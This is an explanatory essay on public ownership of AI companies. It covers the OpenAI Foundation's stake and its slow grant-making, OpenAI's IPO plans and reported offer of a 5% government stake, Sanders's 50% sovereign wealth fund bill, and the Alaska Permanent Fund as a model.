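The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, its stake and share rights were worth $167 billion on paper, which made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140 billion of that was equity and $27 billion was rights to further shares.

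The foundation's current percentage stake is unclear because OpenAI has since raised more money. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*, an article published in 2026, values the stake at about $180 billion. That would be 21% of the company at the $852 billion valuation reported in June 2026, though the article's figure may be based on an earlier valuation.

The nonprofit's giving is still small compared with its assets. It made $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, which was roughly 0.025% of its assets at the end of 2025. Most of the 2025 money went to 208 community groups for work such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend $1 billion that year. By summer its fund for community groups had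 awarded another $9.5 million and planned a further $50 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

At a billion dollars a year, which would be a large program for any charity, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet its $25 billion commitment. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it counts as a public charity, a status that the legal scholar Ellen Aprill examines in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. The slow start also has a practical reason. Nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, and it can't use them to fund grants until someone buys them.

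### Musk's lawsuit and the stock listing

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to reverse the conversion and remove Altman. He also sought $150 billion, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Because the case was dismissed over the delay, it didn't settle whether the nonprofit had received a fair price for giving up the cap.

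Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. The recapitalization had made an IPO more practical, because shares whose maximum return differed between investors would be hard to sell to the public. Altman told Fortune in September that the listing would not happen in 2026 and that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

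EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports, without naming its source, that OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. It also reports that OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after demand fell short of its September target of at least $1.4 trillion.

A stock market listing would let the Foundation sell shares more easily and fund much larger grants. Each sale would reduce the Foundation's share of OpenAI's future growth, and the listing would bring in many new shareholders who never agreed to a limit on their returns.

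### Could OpenAI have tried Altman's idea on itself?

When the HackerNoon critic suggested that Altman try his 2017 plan at OpenAI first, OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, so it had no shares to hand out. It could have handed out shares in 2019, when it created a company, or in 2025, when it divided that company's stock, but both times it gave the public's part to the nonprofit.

Altman's proposed 2.5% yearly tax would take about twelve years to acquire a share of a company comparable to the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI. The main difference is that citizens would decide how to use their share under Altman's plan, whereas the Foundation's directors choose which causes to support. If OpenAI had instead divided the Foundation's original $130 billion stake among 250 million American adults, each would have received a one-time grant of shares worth only $520.

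## What is OpenAI offering the public now, and who should set the terms?

In April 2026, six months after the recapitalization, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public purposes. The proposal appeared in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, along with ideas such as a 32-hour working week.

OpenAI's proposed fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares, according to the OpenAI passage that Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the first money would come from. The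 Next Web (2026) took this to mean that AI companies would supply part of it. The passage doesn't specify an amount, a payout rate, or who would manage the fund or vote its shares.

OpenAI also called for shifting taxes from labor to capital. Fortune (2026) reported that it suggested higher taxes on corporate income, the capital gains of the richest and "sustained AI-driven returns", and raised the possibility of taxing automated labor. Like Altman in 2021, it expected taxes on wages to bring in less, and it warned that Social Security and other programs depend on them, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike Altman, OpenAI did not name a tax rate.

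OpenAI calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" on the paper's web page. It invites others to improve them or "choose among" them "through the democratic process". It also offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June, it had received more than 400 responses.

### The 5% offer

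Altman had taken a more specific idea to the government long before the paper came out. CNBC reported in June 2026 that OpenAI and the Trump administration had been discussing a government stake in the company for over a year without agreeing on terms (The Decoder, *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*). On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

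On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its stock. Altman had suggested that every leading US AI developer give the same percentage to a fund modeled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. He had reportedly raised the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Financial Times' sources described the talks as conceptual and said that a deal might need an act of Congress. One possibility was to put shares into "Trump accounts", the federal investment accounts for children, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

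There has been little visible progress since. In its 28 August 2026 report, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the White House had released no details as of July. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement by early December.

No other developer has publicly agreed to give 5%. Google and Meta have not commented on the proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". However, Anthropic is exploring a "digital dividend" that would pay Americans from taxes on the AI sector, according to Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026). It has also supported investment accounts for everyone, with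 priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, made a far larger demand in June. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, now before the US Senate, each covered company would issue new shares until the government held 50% of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Its existing owners would keep their shares, but their percentage of the company would halve.

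Altman asked to see Sanders soon after the senator announced the plan, and they talked for nearly an hour. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026) in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, Altman said he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50%. Yet the tax he proposed in 2021, also payable in new shares, would have taken half of each company in about 27 years. The two plans differ mainly in speed and in who would hold the voting rights, since Altman would have passed the shares on to citizens.

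Sanders would give the votes to a seven-member commission appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It would also choose as many directors of each company as its shares allowed. Those directors could put public safety, worker welfare or the environment ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to other shareholders. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, and would usually win because the other owners would rarely all vote together.

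The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with other lines of business, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the enormous number of companies involved as one of the bill's practical problems.

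The 50% transfer would happen once, but companies would also owe the government a matching share for every new share they issued later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion from investors and is then worth $110 billion. The government's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion although it has paid nothing, and the other existing owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. AI companies constantly need new money, so this rule might discourage investment more than the original transfer would. It would also push them to borrow instead of selling shares.

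Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says it could pay every American $1,000 a year. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion, but Congress would have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care or housing instead of checks. The source of the cash is also unclear, because the bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make payments, and many AI companies pay small dividends or none.

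The Congressional Research Service notes only that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason (2026), argues that the plan is confiscation and violates the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Supporters writing for the LPE Project, a left-leaning law and economics site, answer that it is a tax, and that taxes don't have to be in cash. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That case supports collecting a tax in something other than cash, but it doesn't settle whether Congress can take half of a company, along with half the votes, and call it a tax. A voluntary gift would largely avoid this question.

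### How much is 5% worth?

At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $170 for each of 250 million American adults. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each adult would get about $7 a year.

How much other companies would add depends on which ones joined and whether Altman's 5% would apply to a whole company or only to its AI business. That distinction matters for a company like Alphabet, which is worth trillions. Every $1 trillion of company value would add $200 to each adult's stake and $8 to the yearly payment. Sanders's $7 trillion estimate implies that the companies covered by his bill are worth about $14 trillion, which is an upper estimate for a broad version of the offer.

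| Stake | Total value | Value per adult | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $170 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $250 | $10 |
| 5% of companies worth $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,800 | $112 |
| 50% of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $28,000 | $1,120 |

For 5% stakes to pay each adult $1,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth $125 trillion, two and a half times what Altman thought all US companies were worth in 2021. The offer could become valuable if AI companies grow enormously, but at today's valuations it wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

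Altman's 2021 levy would have collected about the same share of OpenAI in two years and continued after that. The 5% is a one-time gift, so the public's percentage would shrink whenever OpenAI sold new shares to investors.

If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, every existing owner's stake would shrink by 5%. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that is supposed to benefit everyone, would lose $9 billion of its $180 billion stake. That is more than a fifth of the whole gift, and it would go to a fund for Americans.

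### Is Alaska a good model?

Alaska set up its oil fund, the Permanent Fund, in 1976 and has paid dividends from it for decades. That record is the best evidence that a government can keep sharing wealth this way. But the payments vary from year to year, and according to Sanders's bill, each resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. In recent years the fund has also helped pay for the state budget, so dividends compete with other public spending.

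Critics object that Alaska was sharing something it already owned or controlled, a point an analyst named DeHaven makes against Sanders in an article by Thomson Reuters, a tax information publisher. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, so the public has a claim on them too. That is a reasonable argument for sharing the wealth, but it doesn't show what percentage the public should get, and it applies to writers in Kenya as much as to writers in Ohio.

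The financial difference is at least as important. Alaska turned income from one risky industry into a broad set of investments, whereas a fund that kept donated AI stock would tie citizens' payments to one risky industry. OpenAI seems to recognize this, since its April paper calls for diversified assets, but to diversify, the fund would have to sell much of the stock it received.

### Should the developer design the deal?

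Altman proposed the 5%, and Tom's Hardware noted that it was the smallest figure anyone had suggested for public ownership of AI. OpenAI would also decide when to give, and its record with the profit cap is a reason to be careful about promises to give later. Shares are better than a promise in this respect, because a fund would own them from the day it received them. A gift might also be quicker than a tax, since a company that has agreed to give is unlikely to sue. But the American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that Congress would at least have to create a fund and choose an agency to receive the shares. If Congress has to pass a law anyway, it can also set the percentage.

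A second problem is that the government regulates the companies it would partly own. Six days before the report of the 5% stake, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lutnick, one of the officials with whom Altman discussed the stake, had reportedly warned him not to release the model without approval. If the government owned shares, each delay could cost it money. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reuters that such deals make the government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public interest.

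Supporters can reply that the government already has a financial interest in these companies, because it collects 21% of their taxable profits. Another 5% wouldn't change its incentives much, and citizens who shared in AI's profits might be more willing to accept its costs. But the corporate tax applies to every company, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favor it over competitors. If all the leading developers contributed, as Altman suggests, officials would have less reason to favor OpenAI, but they would still be tempted to go easy on the whole industry. An independent fund with nonvoting shares would help more, although Sanders would object that the public needs the votes to make AI safer.

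The public could also end up paying for a rescue. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the fund would in effect put every citizen into an AI mutual fund and tie social programs to the industry's success. The Congressional Research Service warns that earlier technology booms, such as the railways and the dot-coms, often ended in crashes. But donated shares cost the public nothing, so if they became worthless, the public would lose only what it was given. Such stakes can also pay off. The government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Axios reported that the shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026.

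Public pressure for a bailout would grow with the size of the payments. Few voters would demand one to protect $7 a year, but many might to protect $1,000. Sanders's bill would sensibly forbid the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still use other money to do so.

Others suspect that OpenAI is offering a little now to avoid paying much more later. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, gave his alternative on X: "JUST. TAX. THEM." OpenAI's best defense is that it also proposed higher taxes on capital in its own paper, so the gift could be in addition to those taxes. But the gift, which is small, is the only part of its program with a number attached. The defense would be much stronger if OpenAI supported a bill with a specific tax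 rate.

The payments would also go only to Americans, although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. Dividing the $42.6 billion among 8 billion people would give each about $5. The practical argument for starting with one country is that Congress can create a fund for Americans, and no global body has that power. Other governments could tax AI companies on their local sales, and the Foundation can make grants abroad. But poorer countries may have little power to collect such a tax, and Altman's universal basic compute was at least meant to include them.

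Salvaggio's broadest criticism is that the April paper is marketing presented as policy. He compares it with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of the most advanced models, reports of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. OpenAI then recommended auditing and incident reporting in its 2026 paper. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules. Even so, the episode is a good reason to judge OpenAI by the laws it supports rather than the ideas it publishes.

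Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, also expects technology companies to serve their own interests, but he thinks the paper should be taken seriously because politicians have produced nothing as comprehensive. A company's motives don't make a public fund a bad idea, and other people can use the idea for their own purposes. Sanders has already done so in his bill, quoting OpenAI's description of the public wealth fund as evidence that the industry supports one, and then asking for ten times as much of the company.
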